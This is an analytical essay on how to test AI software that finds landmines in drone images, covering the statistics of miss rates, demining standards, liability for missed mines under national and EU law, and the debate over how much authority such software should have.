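(1 − m)ⁿ

A poor detector can get lucky in a short test. Statisticians usually rule out any miss rate that would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that remains plausible:

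m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a detector finds seven mines out of seven, its miss rate could still be as high as 35%, because a detector with that miss rate would find all seven one time in 20.

| Mines in the test, all found | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 27 (as in the UNDP minefield) | 10.5% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 3,360 | 0.089% |

The last row corresponds to the 99.91% detection probability needed when a dig costs $20 and a missed mine costs $2 million. If a missed mine instead costs $400,000, as in the survey of Cambodian villagers, testing on about 670 mines would be enough.

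The test can continue after a miss, but it then needs more mines. To show a miss rate below 0.1%, testers need about 4,700 mines if the detector misses one and 6,300 if it misses two.

Good detectors will often fail a test that requires them to find all 3,000 mines. A detector that misses one mine in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of missing at least one. Even a detector that misses one in 10,000 would fail about a quarter of the time. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs either a detector much better than the requirement or a much larger test that allows some misses.

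Rejecting a detector takes much less testing than approving one. A detector with a 0.1% miss rate would have only a 1% chance of missing any of ten mines, so one miss among ten replicas on safe ground is strong evidence that its miss rate is higher. The detectors for drone images don't need a 3,000-mine test yet, because in the SULAND_v2 study even RF-DETR-Large missed about a third of the labelled mines in the American images.

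### Why the count starts again for a new mine, soil or season

The formula works only if the test mines resemble the mines in the field and each one is a separate trial. If a test uses 20 photographs of each of 150 mines, and all 20 of a mine's photographs always give the same result, the test has 150 separate trials, not 3,000, and the highest plausible miss rate is still 2%.

Combining results for different mine types can hide a weakness in detecting one of them. Suppose a test of 3,000 mines includes 30 of a rare type. A perfect score limits the overall miss rate to 0.1%, but the miss rate for the rare type could still be as high as 9.5%.

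A test result can apply only to the type of mine tested. Nuclear quadrupole resonance detectors, for example, send radio pulses into the ground and pick up the response of the explosive itself, so deminers could use them to decide which metal signals to ignore. Rabie and Basto report that early field trials suggest these detectors could speed up clearance by as much as 30%. But developers have so far optimised them for the explosive RDX. TNT gives a weaker signal, and a metal casing hides the explosive altogether. Finding 3,000 plastic mines filled with RDX would therefore not show that a detector could find one filled with TNT.

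Weather can matter as much as the mine. In *Odyssey 2025*, a project in the desert of northern Chad, the charity Humanity & Inclusion located buried mines using infrared cameras on drones. The strength of the heat signal varied from day to day, however, and the project team warned against generalising without data from more places, according to the Institute for Security Studies and ICRC's *New technologies to address explosive hazards in Africa* (2025). (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross.)

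Five mine types, four soils and three seasons make 60 combinations. Testing each with 3,000 mines would take 180,000 mines, which is more than anyone will test. Testers can use fewer mines by testing only the hardest conditions, if they have good reason to think the others are easier. For a metal detector, much of that reason comes from physics. A detector that responds to a small piece of metal at a given depth will generally respond to a larger piece of the same metal nearer the surface in the same soil. Even this can go wrong. On one US range, a buried test item gave a weaker signal than the minimum the survey team had expected. Neural networks offer no comparable assurance. A network may recognise a mine in snow and miss it on gravel because of the pictures it was trained on.

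A software update can also invalidate an old test result, because retraining may change how the network responds to any image, including ones it used to get right. The two Binghamton models show how this could go unnoticed. The model trained with everyday objects had much higher precision on familiar images than the other, but even lower recall at new places. An organisation that switched to it would see fewer false alarms at familiar sites and could easily mistake that for an overall improvement.

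If testers have kept the images and the mines' positions, they can run the new version on the same data overnight. But a test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions, each with a miss rate of 0.1%, on the same 3,000 mines. If their errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version finds every mine by luck. Testers therefore need to keep some data that developers have never seen, and to count failed attempts as well as the final success.

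### How detectors, dogs and machines earn acceptance

No deminer or dog has to find 3,000 mines in a row before starting work. National authorities rely on several weaker kinds of evidence, most of them set out in the International Mine Action Standards (IMAS), which include the UNMAS standard on land release.

Rabie and Basto note that metal detectors are the only detection system with a dedicated test protocol (07.05/2003) in this series. A detector that does well in a test can still be unsuitable for a particular task. Some countries, for example, require clearance to a greater depth than metal detectors can effectively reach.

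A newer protocol for dogs and other detection animals concentrates on the people who work with them, setting out 115 competencies for handlers, team leaders and instructors (Hartley, Pechera and Logie, *IMAS*). This makes sense because an animal's performance varies with heat, wind, humidity and fatigue, and somebody has to notice when it is no longer searching properly.

Authorities also accredit the organisation that uses the detector, dog or machine. According to UNMAS, accreditation and monitoring should confirm that the organisation has competent staff, appropriate equipment, approved procedures and a way to find and correct its shortcomings. An authority could similarly accredit an organisation to use a named version of image software at a fixed threshold, on photographs taken from a stated height over specified kinds of ground.

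After clearance, inspectors may search a sample of the land again. Suppose a team has left 20 mines in a field, and the inspectors search a random tenth of it, where they would find 95% of any mines present. They have an 86% chance of finding at least one mine, but only a 9.5% chance if the team left just one. Sampling is therefore likely to reveal careless work but will usually fail to find an occasional missed mine.

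The 3/n rule also applies to areas. To show that fewer than one mine remains per 100 hectares, inspectors would have to search 300 hectares thoroughly and find nothing. At the average clearance prices given earlier, this search would cost about $1.1 million in Cambodia and $32 million in Lebanon.

By this arithmetic, testing has not established a miss rate of 0.1% for the methods already in use either. One reason to ask more of software is that a fault in it can recur in every field where an organisation uses it, while a careless deminer endangers only the ground that person has searched. A large test is also more useful for software, because every copy of a program behaves identically on the same data, whereas an authority can learn little about one dog from another dog's score.

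Planted test items, as on the US ranges, can reveal a sudden drop in the software's performance after acceptance. If a team plants ten in each field and the software's miss rate jumps to 5%, there is a 40% chance that it misses at least one planted item in the first field and a 92% chance that it does so by the end of the fifth.

### Where thousands of test mines could come from

The mines that deminers dig up every day are probably the most practical source of proof. Teams using the HSTAMIDS dual-sensor detector found 56,907 mines, almost 17 times the 3,360 in the last row of the table. A demining organisation could test the software during ordinary clearance by recording how it classifies each metal signal and then digging regardless. At one mine per 100 signals, finding 3,360 mines would take 336,000 digs. At $20 each, those digs would cost $6.7 million, but the organisation would have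 to do them anyway.

UNMAS already expects organisations to record the type, depth, position and condition of each item they find, and to analyse how well their equipment performs against different hazards. They would also need to save the sensor readings and the software's classification. Such a test can't count mines that the metal detector missed, so the software's miss rate would be in addition to the detector's.

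A team could photograph the ground by drone before clearance and compare the software's marks with what the deminers later find. This would be a tougher test than most image benchmarks, because mines the software missed under grass or soil would count as errors. They should count if anyone plans to treat a photograph with no marks as evidence that the ground is safe. Rabie and Basto call for centralised datasets of this kind, with verified data from real operations.

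On a test field, the organisers know where every item is, including mines that deminers might miss, and every developer can work on the same ground. But a perfect score on the roughly 150 items in Oklahoma would still be consistent with a miss rate of 2% in that soil, and would give an authority little evidence about performance in wet clay in Cambodia. Ten such fields, each in a different country, would provide 1,500 items and a much better idea of how performance varies. The organisers would have to keep the positions secret from developers.

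Sharing results would also help. The Institute for Security Studies and ICRC recommend building a repository of practice from pilot projects. Paying for this work is harder. Rabie and Basto describe short funding cycles and little tolerance for experimentation. They also observe that testers usually assess new sensors in isolation, with little investment in learning how they fit into field procedures.

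### What the standards allow

International standards change slowly. GICHD's *Mine action standards* explains that a Review Board debates each proposal and sends it through a Steering Group to the United Nations for endorsement. The board has 27 member organisations, according to the IMAS website. Hartley and colleagues report that the documents published in late 2022 and early 2023 took nearly two years. A software developer might release several versions in that time, so a standard is better suited to specifying how to test software than to approving a particular product.

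In November 2025, the Institute for Security Studies and ICRC found no published standards for using drones in mine action, no test protocols for airborne sensors, and nothing in IMAS about analysing images with AI. They suggested judging new tools by NASA's technology readiness levels, which run from 1 to 9. A tool would need level 5 for a controlled field evaluation and level 8 or 9 for full use. They put AI image analysis at 7 or 8. The scale can help decide whether a tool is ready for a field trial, but it doesn't set a maximum miss rate, and ordinary drone cameras are at level 9 even though they cannot detect buried mines.

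According to Rabie and Basto, the land release standard, IMAS 07.11, had by June 2026 incorporated remote sensing, including satellite images and drone sensors, in both non-technical and technical survey. It remains unsettled how much an image in which nothing is detected should count towards releasing land. Rabie and Basto list two open research questions: what criteria would let remote-sensing data support cancellation and reduction, and what accreditation and quality checks would make the data credible under "all reasonable effort". They add that the lack of clear procedures makes institutions reluctant to use aerial surveys for this purpose.

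The 2019 version of the standard had already allowed for new methods. It called for survey teams to use all relevant ways of gathering information, and for objective criteria to quantify the value of each type of non-technical survey information. The value of a photograph in which the software found no mine would depend mainly on how likely the software was to find one if it had been there.

*Technical Note 07.11/03* leaves it to national standards to define how much effort is enough for the desired confidence. An authority that wanted to accept software's decisions could therefore set a minimum detection probability in its own rules and specify the test needed to demonstrate it.

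Ukraine's national standard on land release, SSU 8820-5:2024, regulates the analysis of drone and satellite images for surveying areas affected by explosive ordnance, which gives survey teams a formal basis for using them. *State standardization now recognizes the use of UAV and satellite imagery*, an announcement by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes the standard as harmonised with IMAS and drafted with support from GICHD and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The announcement does not mention a required detection probability or any provision for software to cancel land by itself.

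### Confirming a hazard and cancelling one

To confirm a hazard from an image, a team needs to know that the object is ordnance and roughly where it lies. The software's miss rate does not matter for this, and deminers usually discover a mistake when they reach the spot. Testing is also easy, because if deminers check 59 confirmed points and find ordnance at every one, the error rate for such points is unlikely to exceed 5%.

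Images can also supply indirect evidence of a hazard. In Angola, the HALO Trust used LiDAR, a laser scanner that can map the ground beneath vegetation, and found traces of trenches, craters and foxholes at every site it surveyed. These traces can help a survey team decide where to draw a boundary, although the scanner does not detect the mines themselves. The Institute for Security Studies and ICRC quote the project's conclusion that remote sensing complements conventional survey and does not replace it.

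Cancelling land offers the largest savings. GICHD (2011) cites a study of 15 programmes in 2004 in which only 2% of 292 square kilometres of physically cleared land had been contaminated. But before a team cancels land because an image shows nothing, it needs to know how often the software misses mines, including those the camera could not see, and to be sure that the photographs cover all the ground.

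The acceptable miss rate depends on how much work the software's verdict would save. Suppose a hectare has a 2% chance of holding one mine, clearing it would cost $3,700 at Cambodia's average, and a missed mine costs $2 million. Leaving the hectare uncleared makes sense if the chance of a mine is below about one in 540. For a search that finds nothing to lower the chance that far, the software can miss no more than about 9% of mines. Finding all 32 mines in a test would be enough to show this. The test for single metal signals needs about a hundred times as many mines, mainly because the verdict there saves $20 instead of $3,700.

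A test with 32 mines is quite feasible, so the main obstacle for this use is how many mines are visible in the photographs. If soil and grass hide more than 9% of the mines, no software working from ordinary photographs can qualify.

The figure of 32 also depends heavily on its assumptions. If a contaminated hectare typically holds ten mines, and the software tends to miss all of them or none, a mistake does ten times as much harm and the test needs about 330 separate contaminated sites. At Lebanon's average clearance cost, the rule would leave the original hectare uncleared without any test, because the break-even chance of a mine would be about 5%. Few authorities would accept that, and a fixed limit on risk would avoid it.

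Images may do more for cancellation by showing how people use the land. In South Sudan, for example, a field can be released after several seasons of cultivation without any sign of ordnance, and satellite images could show that people had farmed it. The software would only have to distinguish ploughed land from fallow, and testers could collect thousands of examples from safe farmland without planting any mines. Surveyors would still have to ask the farmers whether anyone had found ordnance or had an accident there.

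## Who answers for a missed mine

When a mine goes off in a field that the authorities have declared safe, the urgent tasks are to help the victim and check whether the surrounding fields are dangerous too, while working out who is to blame takes longer. The treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions oblige states to clear contaminated land, but neither deals with liability, according to GICHD's *Integrating Liability into Land Release Frameworks* (2025). Liability depends on national law, the national standards for mine action and the contract for each task.

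### An accident on cancelled land

Suppose a drone takes 2,000 photographs of a six-hectare field that an old record lists as possibly mined. Software marks 40 points, all in the northern two hectares. An analyst checks the marks, confirms 12 as PFM-1 mines and accepts the software's map. The survey team has no other evidence of mines in the southern four hectares, so its leader recommends cancelling them. The national authority agrees, and nobody clears that ground. Fourteen months later, a farmer loses a foot there to a PFM-1 that the software never marked.

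UNMAS holds the state responsible for victims on all affected land, whether a team cleared it, cancelled it or did not know about it. On that principle, the farmer's treatment should not have to wait for investigators to find out who made a mistake.

The national authority sets the criteria for cancelling land. If it accepted this map without having a rule on photographs in which software finds nothing, it shares responsibility for the error. *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* makes clear that the official who signs acts in an official capacity, not a personal one.

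A task order makes the demining organisation responsible for the field until handover. If a mine turns up later, UNMAS considers the organisation not liable in principle as long as it applied the agreed policy properly. It is liable in principle for an accident if it was grossly negligent, lacked accreditation, wilfully broke the national standards or made gross procedural errors. Neither rule covers ordinary carelessness, such as an analyst skimming a map at the end of a long day, which falls short of applying the policy properly but is hardly gross negligence. For such cases, UNMAS offers only the general principle that the outcome of a dispute should depend on how well the organisation carried out the process.

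UNMAS also asks each authority to define the liability of the individuals who survey and clear land, which would include the team leader and the analyst. In many legal systems, the employer pays for an employee's ordinary mistakes at work. The analyst is therefore more likely to lose their job than to pay damages, although gross negligence can lead to criminal charges.

GICHD's diagram of shared liability puts companies that supply equipment and services in the same group as demining organisations, so a software supplier probably belongs there too. The diagram also includes landowners, who take over land on stated terms, such as the depth of clearance. Someone who digs a two-metre foundation on land cleared to 13 centimetres may be partly responsible for an accident. The farmer did not exceed any such limit, because nobody had cleared the field.

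### Four national rules

GICHD compares the standards of four countries, which treat a missed mine very differently.

| Country | Year of standard | Position after handover | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 2009 | Liability has passed to the government | The government answers for it |
| Laos | 2007 | No liability unless an investigation finds that the organisation failed to meet the standards | The organisation must clear the land again if it is still operating |
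| Lebanon | 2020 | No liability if the organisation made all reasonable effort | An independent investigation decides |
| Mozambique | 2002 | The organisation remains responsible for its work | National law and the contract decide any claim |

In Jordan, the farmer would seek redress from the government. In Laos, an investigation might send the organisation back to clear the field, but the farmer would have to seek compensation under ordinary national law. In Mozambique, the farmer might have a claim against the organisation, which could have left the country by then.

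The Jordanian and Mozambican rules come from chapters on what happens after clearance, and nobody cleared this field, so a lawyer could argue that the rules do not cover cancelled land. An authority that wants to use software to help decide which land to cancel should therefore say explicitly who is liable for land that no deminer has searched.

Lebanon has since replaced its 2020 standard. Under its *Guide for Land Release* (2023), the Lebanon Mine Action Center (LMAC) decides whether land needs more survey, clearance or no further work. Both LMAC and demining organisations must demonstrate all reasonable effort. An investigator would have to examine LMAC's decision as well as the analyst's, which is a good reason to appoint someone from outside LMAC.

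Each rule also gives people a different reason to be careful. In Jordan, the government becomes responsible for any mines the software missed when it accepts the land, so it has to ask for evidence of the miss rate beforehand. The Mozambican rule gives the organisation a lasting reason to check its software. But it could make surveyors even more reluctant to cancel safe land, and many already draw hazardous areas too large because they fear blame.

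Wherever the accident happens, investigators must establish whether the mine lay on released land and whether anyone departed from the law, the contract or the approved procedures. *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* gives a fictional example, based on real situations, in which someone found a mine near a community where an organisation had cleared land. The organisation's reports recorded the exact boundaries of its work, so investigators could conclude that the mine lay outside the area it had been asked to clear. They absolved the organisation, and the authority then reviewed its criteria for cancelling land. In the farmer's case, those criteria would be in question from the start.

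### What the records would have to contain

The test of all reasonable effort is whether anyone could have expected the search to find any mines that were there. Suppose the software finds 87% of visible mines, as Safe Pro's model did on a Hungarian test range, and grass hides half the mines in the southern part of the field. The software then has about a 44% chance of finding any particular mine there. Having a person check only the spots the software marked does not raise that chance. It would be hard to argue that anyone could have expected this search to find a given mine there.

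Other evidence could make the case stronger. *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* suggests several possible grounds for cancelling land:

- Three years of cultivation to a depth of ten centimetres, confirmed by two informants besides the landowner.
- Several months of moderate to heavy traffic by people and vehicles.
- Three months of construction work to a depth of one metre without an accident.

None of these relies on software having found nothing in a photograph. The same note lists the documents an audit trail should include, such as training records, equipment tests and logs of key decisions. The list dates from 2021 and has no entry specifically for software. A useful file for the farmer's field would need at least the following.

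| Who keeps it | Record | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| National authority | Its rule on unmarked photographs and its reasons for accepting the report | Whether anyone had approved this use of the software |
| Demining organisation | The miss rate on similar ground, the threshold, and who chose it and why | Whether the organisation had reason to expect the software to find this mine |
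| Drone pilot | Date, height, gaps in coverage and areas hidden by plants | Whether the camera could have seen the mine |
| Software supplier | Model version, settings and all scores, including those below the threshold | How the software scored that spot |
| Analyst | Photographs opened, time spent, and marks rejected with reasons | Whether a person looked at the spot |
| Team leader | Interviews, other evidence and the reasons for cancelling | Whether the decision depended on the photographs alone |

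If the organisation still has the photographs and the supplier still has the same version of the model, investigators can repeat the search. They might find that the software gave the mine a score of 0.41 when the threshold was 0.5. Whoever chose that threshold would then have to justify it. If the mine is plainly visible but the software gave it no score at all, the organisation has to explain whether it had tested the software on similar ground, and the supplier has to explain what it had promised. If grass covered the mine, the team leader and the authority both made the mistake of treating pictures of long grass as evidence of safe ground.

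Investigators can't distinguish these cases if the supplier has replaced the model and kept no copy. If the software runs on the supplier's servers, the organisation may not notice the change. The organisation should therefore record the model version with every result and require the supplier to archive that version. Storing the photographs is cheap, since 2,000 of them at ten megabytes each take up 20 gigabytes.

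A detailed file can also count against the people who kept it, for instance by recording that the analyst opened only 40 of the 2,000 photographs. But an organisation without a file has little to support a claim that it made all reasonable effort. In Lebanon, according to GICHD, detailed documentation serves as legal protection.

### What the supplier owes

A contract can settle how the supplier and the demining organisation share the cost of a mistake. Software contracts commonly cap what the supplier will pay. If the cap is one year's subscription, most of the cost of a serious accident will fall on the organisation or the state.

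A small supplier may also be unable to pay much. Safe Pro Group's *Form 10-K* for 2025 records a net loss of $14.3 million and $16.8 million in cash. At $2 million per casualty, eight awards would use up nearly all of that cash. The company warns investors that undetected defects could make it liable for damages. The filing mentions a liability policy for products from the subsidiary that makes its body armour and demining aprons, but SpotlightAI comes from a different unit. A customer should ask what insurance, if any, covers the software.

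By March 2026, SpotlightAI had detected more than 45,000 explosive items in Ukraine. If it finds 87% of visible items there too, it has missed about 6,700. Most of those are probably near items it marked, on land that deminers will search anyway. The supplier's legal risk comes mainly from missed items on land that somebody releases without clearance.

The European Union is about to make claims against software suppliers easier. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product and covers products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. A recital adds that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, as the legal information service DataGuidance (2024) notes.

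If the field were in an EU country, the farmer could claim by proving that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, without proving that the supplier had been careless. A court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the supplier refuses. It can also presume a defect or the causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the farmer shows that the defect or link is likely. The supplier can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

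It is less clear whether a missed mine makes the software defective. A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect", and if a product is meant to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to prevent it. The supplier could reply that its software is meant to find some mines, not to certify land, and that its instructions warned against using it for cancellation. Instructions count, but so does reasonably foreseeable use, and a supplier can easily foresee that someone will treat an unmarked map as evidence of safety. A supplier also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Studies like SULAND_v2 make that defence hard to use for poor performance on unfamiliar ground.

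The analyst's mistake would not reduce what the supplier owes the farmer, because the directive rules out a reduction when a third party also contributed to the damage. A contract between the supplier and the demining organisation cannot limit the farmer's claim either. The supplier may still be able to recover part of the money from the organisation under national law.

These rules have important limits:

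- They do not cover free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, which may include a detector that a university has published.
- The right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, and mines can remain dangerous for much longer.
- They apply to products supplied in the EU. If an American company supplies a Norwegian charity that works in Ukraine, the directive does not settle which country's law applies.

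Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it into service counts as a manufacturer, so a demining organisation that retrains a supplier's model on its own photographs might become one too. This applies only to commercial activity, and a court would have to decide whether a charity's survey work counts as commercial.

### Whether the AI Act applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

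Software that searches drone photographs for mines probably falls outside these duties. The law firm Cooley (2026) lists the main high-risk fields as employment, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure. Systems can also be high-risk if they are safety components of regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, but a web application for drone photographs is not one. The classification is less clear for a classifier built into a dual-sensor detector, because EU law regulates radio equipment.

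In July 2026, the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude functions that merely assist the user, provided that their failure would not endanger health or safety. A missed mine clearly endangers both, so a supplier could not rely on that exclusion. Most mine detection software still escapes the duties because it belongs to neither category.

For systems the Act covers, the duties start on 2 December 2027 in the listed fields and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS also reports a postponement to 2027 or 2028. The Act applies to AI that suppliers place on the EU market or whose output people use in the EU, so it may not apply to a survey in Cambodia. A national authority could still copy the Act's oversight duties into its own standards.

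### The Red Cross's policy

The ICRC adopted an AI policy in 2024 that covers its own work, not that of other demining organisations. In a speech on the ICRC's behalf, *Adopting a Human-centred Approach to the Development and Use of AI*, Staehelin (2025) said the policy's central principle is that people must stay in control of decisions that affect lives, rights and dignity, and that AI cannot replace human judgement or responsibility.

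Devidal, a senior policy adviser at the ICRC, says that in practice this means not using AI without effective safeguards against harm, having qualified professionals review each tool regularly while it is in use, and giving people affected by it a way to complain and obtain a remedy. Devidal adds that staff should be able to explain when, why and how they use AI, and probably shouldn't use it if they can't. For the farmer's village, that would mean telling people before handover that the evidence for the southern four hectares was mostly a set of photographs in which software had found nothing, and some of them might then have asked for a proper search.

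The ICRC and Tsinghua University later hosted the *Beijing Symposium on the Responsible Use of Technology in Humanitarian Action*, where participants agreed that legal and ethical responsibility cannot be shifted to machines. That seems right, but it does not identify which person is responsible. In the farmer's case, at least four people handled the map or the decision based on it.

### The responsibility gap

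The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that no one can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm caused by machines that learn from data. In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee its behaviour well enough. The manufacturer or user of an ordinary machine can do this. But a machine that learns from data follows rules that nobody wrote, and neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

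The farmer's accident seems to fit Matthias's argument, because no engineer told the software to ignore that mine and the analyst never saw it. But the argument is strongest for machines that keep learning during use. The model in a mine detector usually stays fixed between updates, so people can test it. Nobody could have predicted that it would miss this particular mine, but the organisation could have measured how often it misses mines on such ground. People can reasonably be held responsible for relying on a tool whose miss rate is high or was never measured, just as they would be for sending out a deminer with an untested metal detector.

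Other philosophers doubt that the technology creates a responsibility gap. Deborah Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that whether a gap appears depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, not on how complex the machine is. Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with the technology.

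Despite these objections, Matthias is partly right. If everyone had done their job well and the software had passed a demanding test but still missed the mine, perhaps nobody would deserve blame, but the farmer would still need compensation. This can happen with a metal detector too, which is why UNMAS separates the state's responsibility for victims from the question of fault. Similarly, under the EU's product liability rules, a supplier can owe money for a defect without having been careless.

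### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worried about the opposite problem, in which blame falls on someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that blaming the nearest human protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its airspeed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. Public attention focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

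An experiment suggests that the public tends to judge this way. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When both made an error, people blamed the machine less than the human. The farmer's accident also involves errors by both a machine and a human, the analyst named on the map.

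But the idea can excuse too much. An analyst who knew that the software often missed mines in long grass, had the power to refuse the map and accepted it anyway is not a crumple zone. If analysts never had to answer for anything, a careless one would have less reason to improve. Whether it is fair to blame the analyst depends on what the organisation provided.

Time is the easiest thing to check. At three minutes per photograph, reading all 2,000 would take 100 hours. If the organisation allowed one eight-hour day, the analyst had about 14 seconds for each. Eight hours is enough to check 40 marks carefully, but not to search the rest of the photographs. The organisation should either pay for the 100 hours or have the analyst sign a statement that covers only the marks, because a signature under "map checked" would suggest that the analyst had searched everything.

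The analyst also needs training in what ordnance looks like from above and in how this software fails. The analyst's results on planted mines would be better evidence of competence than a certificate from a one-day course on the web application, which would not be enough.

Other people hold some of the information an analyst needs. The supplier knows the model version, the pilot knows where plants hid the ground, and the interviewer may have met a villager who saw something fall there. If none of this reaches the analyst, they cannot tell from an unmarked map whether the software searched bare soil or tall grass.

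Finally, the analyst must be able to reject the map by recording ground as unsearched, or asking for another flight or a technical survey, without first persuading a manager. A manager who overrules the analyst should have to write down why and sign it. Analysts may be unable to use this authority in practice if the organisation is paid by the square metre and every refusal delays payment. Counting refusals is one way to check. If analysts have accepted 500 maps in a row, including some of overgrown fields, they probably do not feel free to reject one.

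When one of these things is missing, responsibility shifts to whoever should have provided it. Suppose the farmer's analyst had one day, no figure for the miss rate and no power to send the map back. It is fair to ask the analyst about the 40 marks, but the manager who set the deadline and the official who accepted the map have to explain why nobody searched the other four hectares.

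## The arguments for less and for more machine authority

Someone has to decide how much of the searching to hand to software before an analyst can be held accountable for a map. Some specialists would keep AI out of mine detection until the evidence is much stronger. The large organisations mostly want it to assist the people who make the decisions. Others want machines to take over more of the work because clearance is slow and deminers die doing it by hand.

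### Keeping AI out of detection for now

Gasser, a consultant who has studied demining technology since the 1990s, makes the fullest case for restraint in a July 2024 editorial, *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?* Gasser calls on the field to reject AI for finding individual mines until extensive research shows beyond reasonable doubt that it is effective and reliable.

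Gasser's argument starts with training data. Two detectors with identical code will behave differently if they were trained on different pictures, and most developers keep their pictures secret, so an outsider cannot properly evaluate the detector. When a detector misses a mine, the fault may lie in the camera, the algorithm or the training data. Gasser objects that the proposed systems leave no audit trail to show which one was at fault, so nobody can be sure of preventing the same failure. He expects developers to offer as proof one or two trials in conditions they have carefully prepared.

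He has also seen this happen before. In the late 1990s he investigated why nearly $1 billion of research funding had produced no matching breakthroughs in mine clearance. Promoters were then offering airborne sensors, thermal imaging and systems that combined data from several sensors, and he estimates that almost no one has adopted them since.

Gasser would use AI now for translation, reports, planning and teaching people to avoid explosives. One of his ideas is a phone app that simulates a child's walk to school, with AI "friends" who suggest safe or unsafe things to do, so that teachers can measure what the child has learned. He fears that a failure of AI in mine detection would discredit these uses too.

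### What later work has answered

Some of his figures need adjusting, and not all in the same direction. He cites a test in which language models gave false but plausible answers 3% to 16% of the time, but those rates don't carry over to the software that searches drone images, which is a different kind of program. He also grants that a drone with AI can detect a few types of surface mine more than 95% of the time, which now looks optimistic. RF-DETR-Large, one of the detectors that performed best on new ground in the SULAND_v2 study, found 67.5% of the labelled mines there.

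Researchers have partly answered the objection about training data by publishing collections such as AMLID and the Oklahoma sensor data. The relabelling of the SULAND images also supported the view that data matter most. But public collections don't show what data a commercial detector was trained on.

The audit trail is mostly record-keeping. Even with complete records, investigators may not learn why the network gave a visible mine a low score, or whether retraining will fix the problem without making the network miss other mines.

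His complaint about limited trials still applies, since the main UNDP minefield held only 27 items and the NPA study did not measure misses. His warning about hype was also justified, because the early publicity for the NPA study promised far more than the final results showed.

The comparison with the 1990s is weaker because uptake of new detection technology is no longer near zero. Norwegian People's Aid now routinely uses AI on drone images, and teams with dual-sensor HSTAMIDS detectors have found tens of thousands of mines, although most deminers still work with an ordinary metal detector.

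A better reply to Gasser is that "individual mine detection" covers two uses. Software can mark mines on ground that deminers will search anyway, or it can be used to decide which ground they skip. In the first use, the software's misses leave no extra mines behind, provided the deminers search just as carefully. Gasser's evidence supports a ban on the second use but gives little reason to ban the first. His standard of proof is also unclear, because he asks both for proof beyond reasonable doubt and for the same safety criteria that manual clearance has to meet. No test has shown that manual clearance misses fewer than one mine in 1,000.

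### AI as an aid to human decisions

GICHD's recent position is close to this distinction. Rabie and Basto expect AI, robotics and combined sensors to improve survey, detection and disposal significantly, but say that no single technology suits every kind of contamination and that "a deminer's toolbox approach remains essential". Their agenda also reflects some of the field's opinion, since they consulted demining organisations, and its reviewers included FSD and Humanity & Inclusion.

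The Institute for Security Studies and ICRC monograph, which presents its contributors' own views, likewise treats deep learning at its present stage as a complement to other methods. In a desert trial in Jordan, software analysing camera and thermal images detected about 90% of the explosive remnants used. The contributors see particular value in mapping how far munitions have scattered after an ammunition store explodes, when a drone can also spot items on roofs.

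This position is strong because it lets organisations use a tool that finds real ordnance without first proving that it rarely misses any, and because they can gather that proof during ordinary clearance.

Its weak point is that people may not be able to review all the data the software processes. The same monograph calculates that a high-resolution video camera can generate over 300 gigabytes of raw data in a half-hour flight, and concludes that people cannot reliably process it all. A person can then review only what the software picks out. The monograph also suggests that the most important use of deep learning may be to shrink confirmed hazardous areas. If land is removed from those areas because the software marked nothing there, the software has gone beyond decision support.

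Supporters of more automation argue that human review takes time and may not help. The pooled experiments from other fields give this some support, but nobody has run such experiments on drone images of minefields.

### How long the land waits

The argument for giving machines more authority begins with the backlog. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), which summarises Mine Action Review's annual count, reports that deminers worldwide cleared 162.88 square kilometres of mined land in 2025 and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines. Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq accounted for 81% of the area, and all other countries together cleared about 31 square kilometres. Croatia is now officially free of known mines, so its contribution should soon disappear from the total. Five European states have also withdrawn from the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

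Ukraine alone had about 132,076 square kilometres at risk of contamination in February 2026, according to a national database cited in ReliefWeb's *Landmines* (2026). Clearing all of it at the world's 2025 pace would take about 810 years. But much of that land holds no mines. Euromaidan Press' *40-tonne machine and fleet of robots* puts the area identified for clearance at about 4,600 square kilometres, which would take 28 years at the same pace.

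Ukraine's pace is hard to judge. *Ukraine demines over 1,300 hectares in September* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the country's military cleared 1,347 hectares in September 2026. A year at that rate would come to about 162 square kilometres, almost exactly the world total for 2025. Either Ukraine has sped up enormously or the two figures count different kinds of work. Anisimova, in *Hidden mines, delayed renewal*, warns against comparing efficiency figures across countries, and this comparison may show why.

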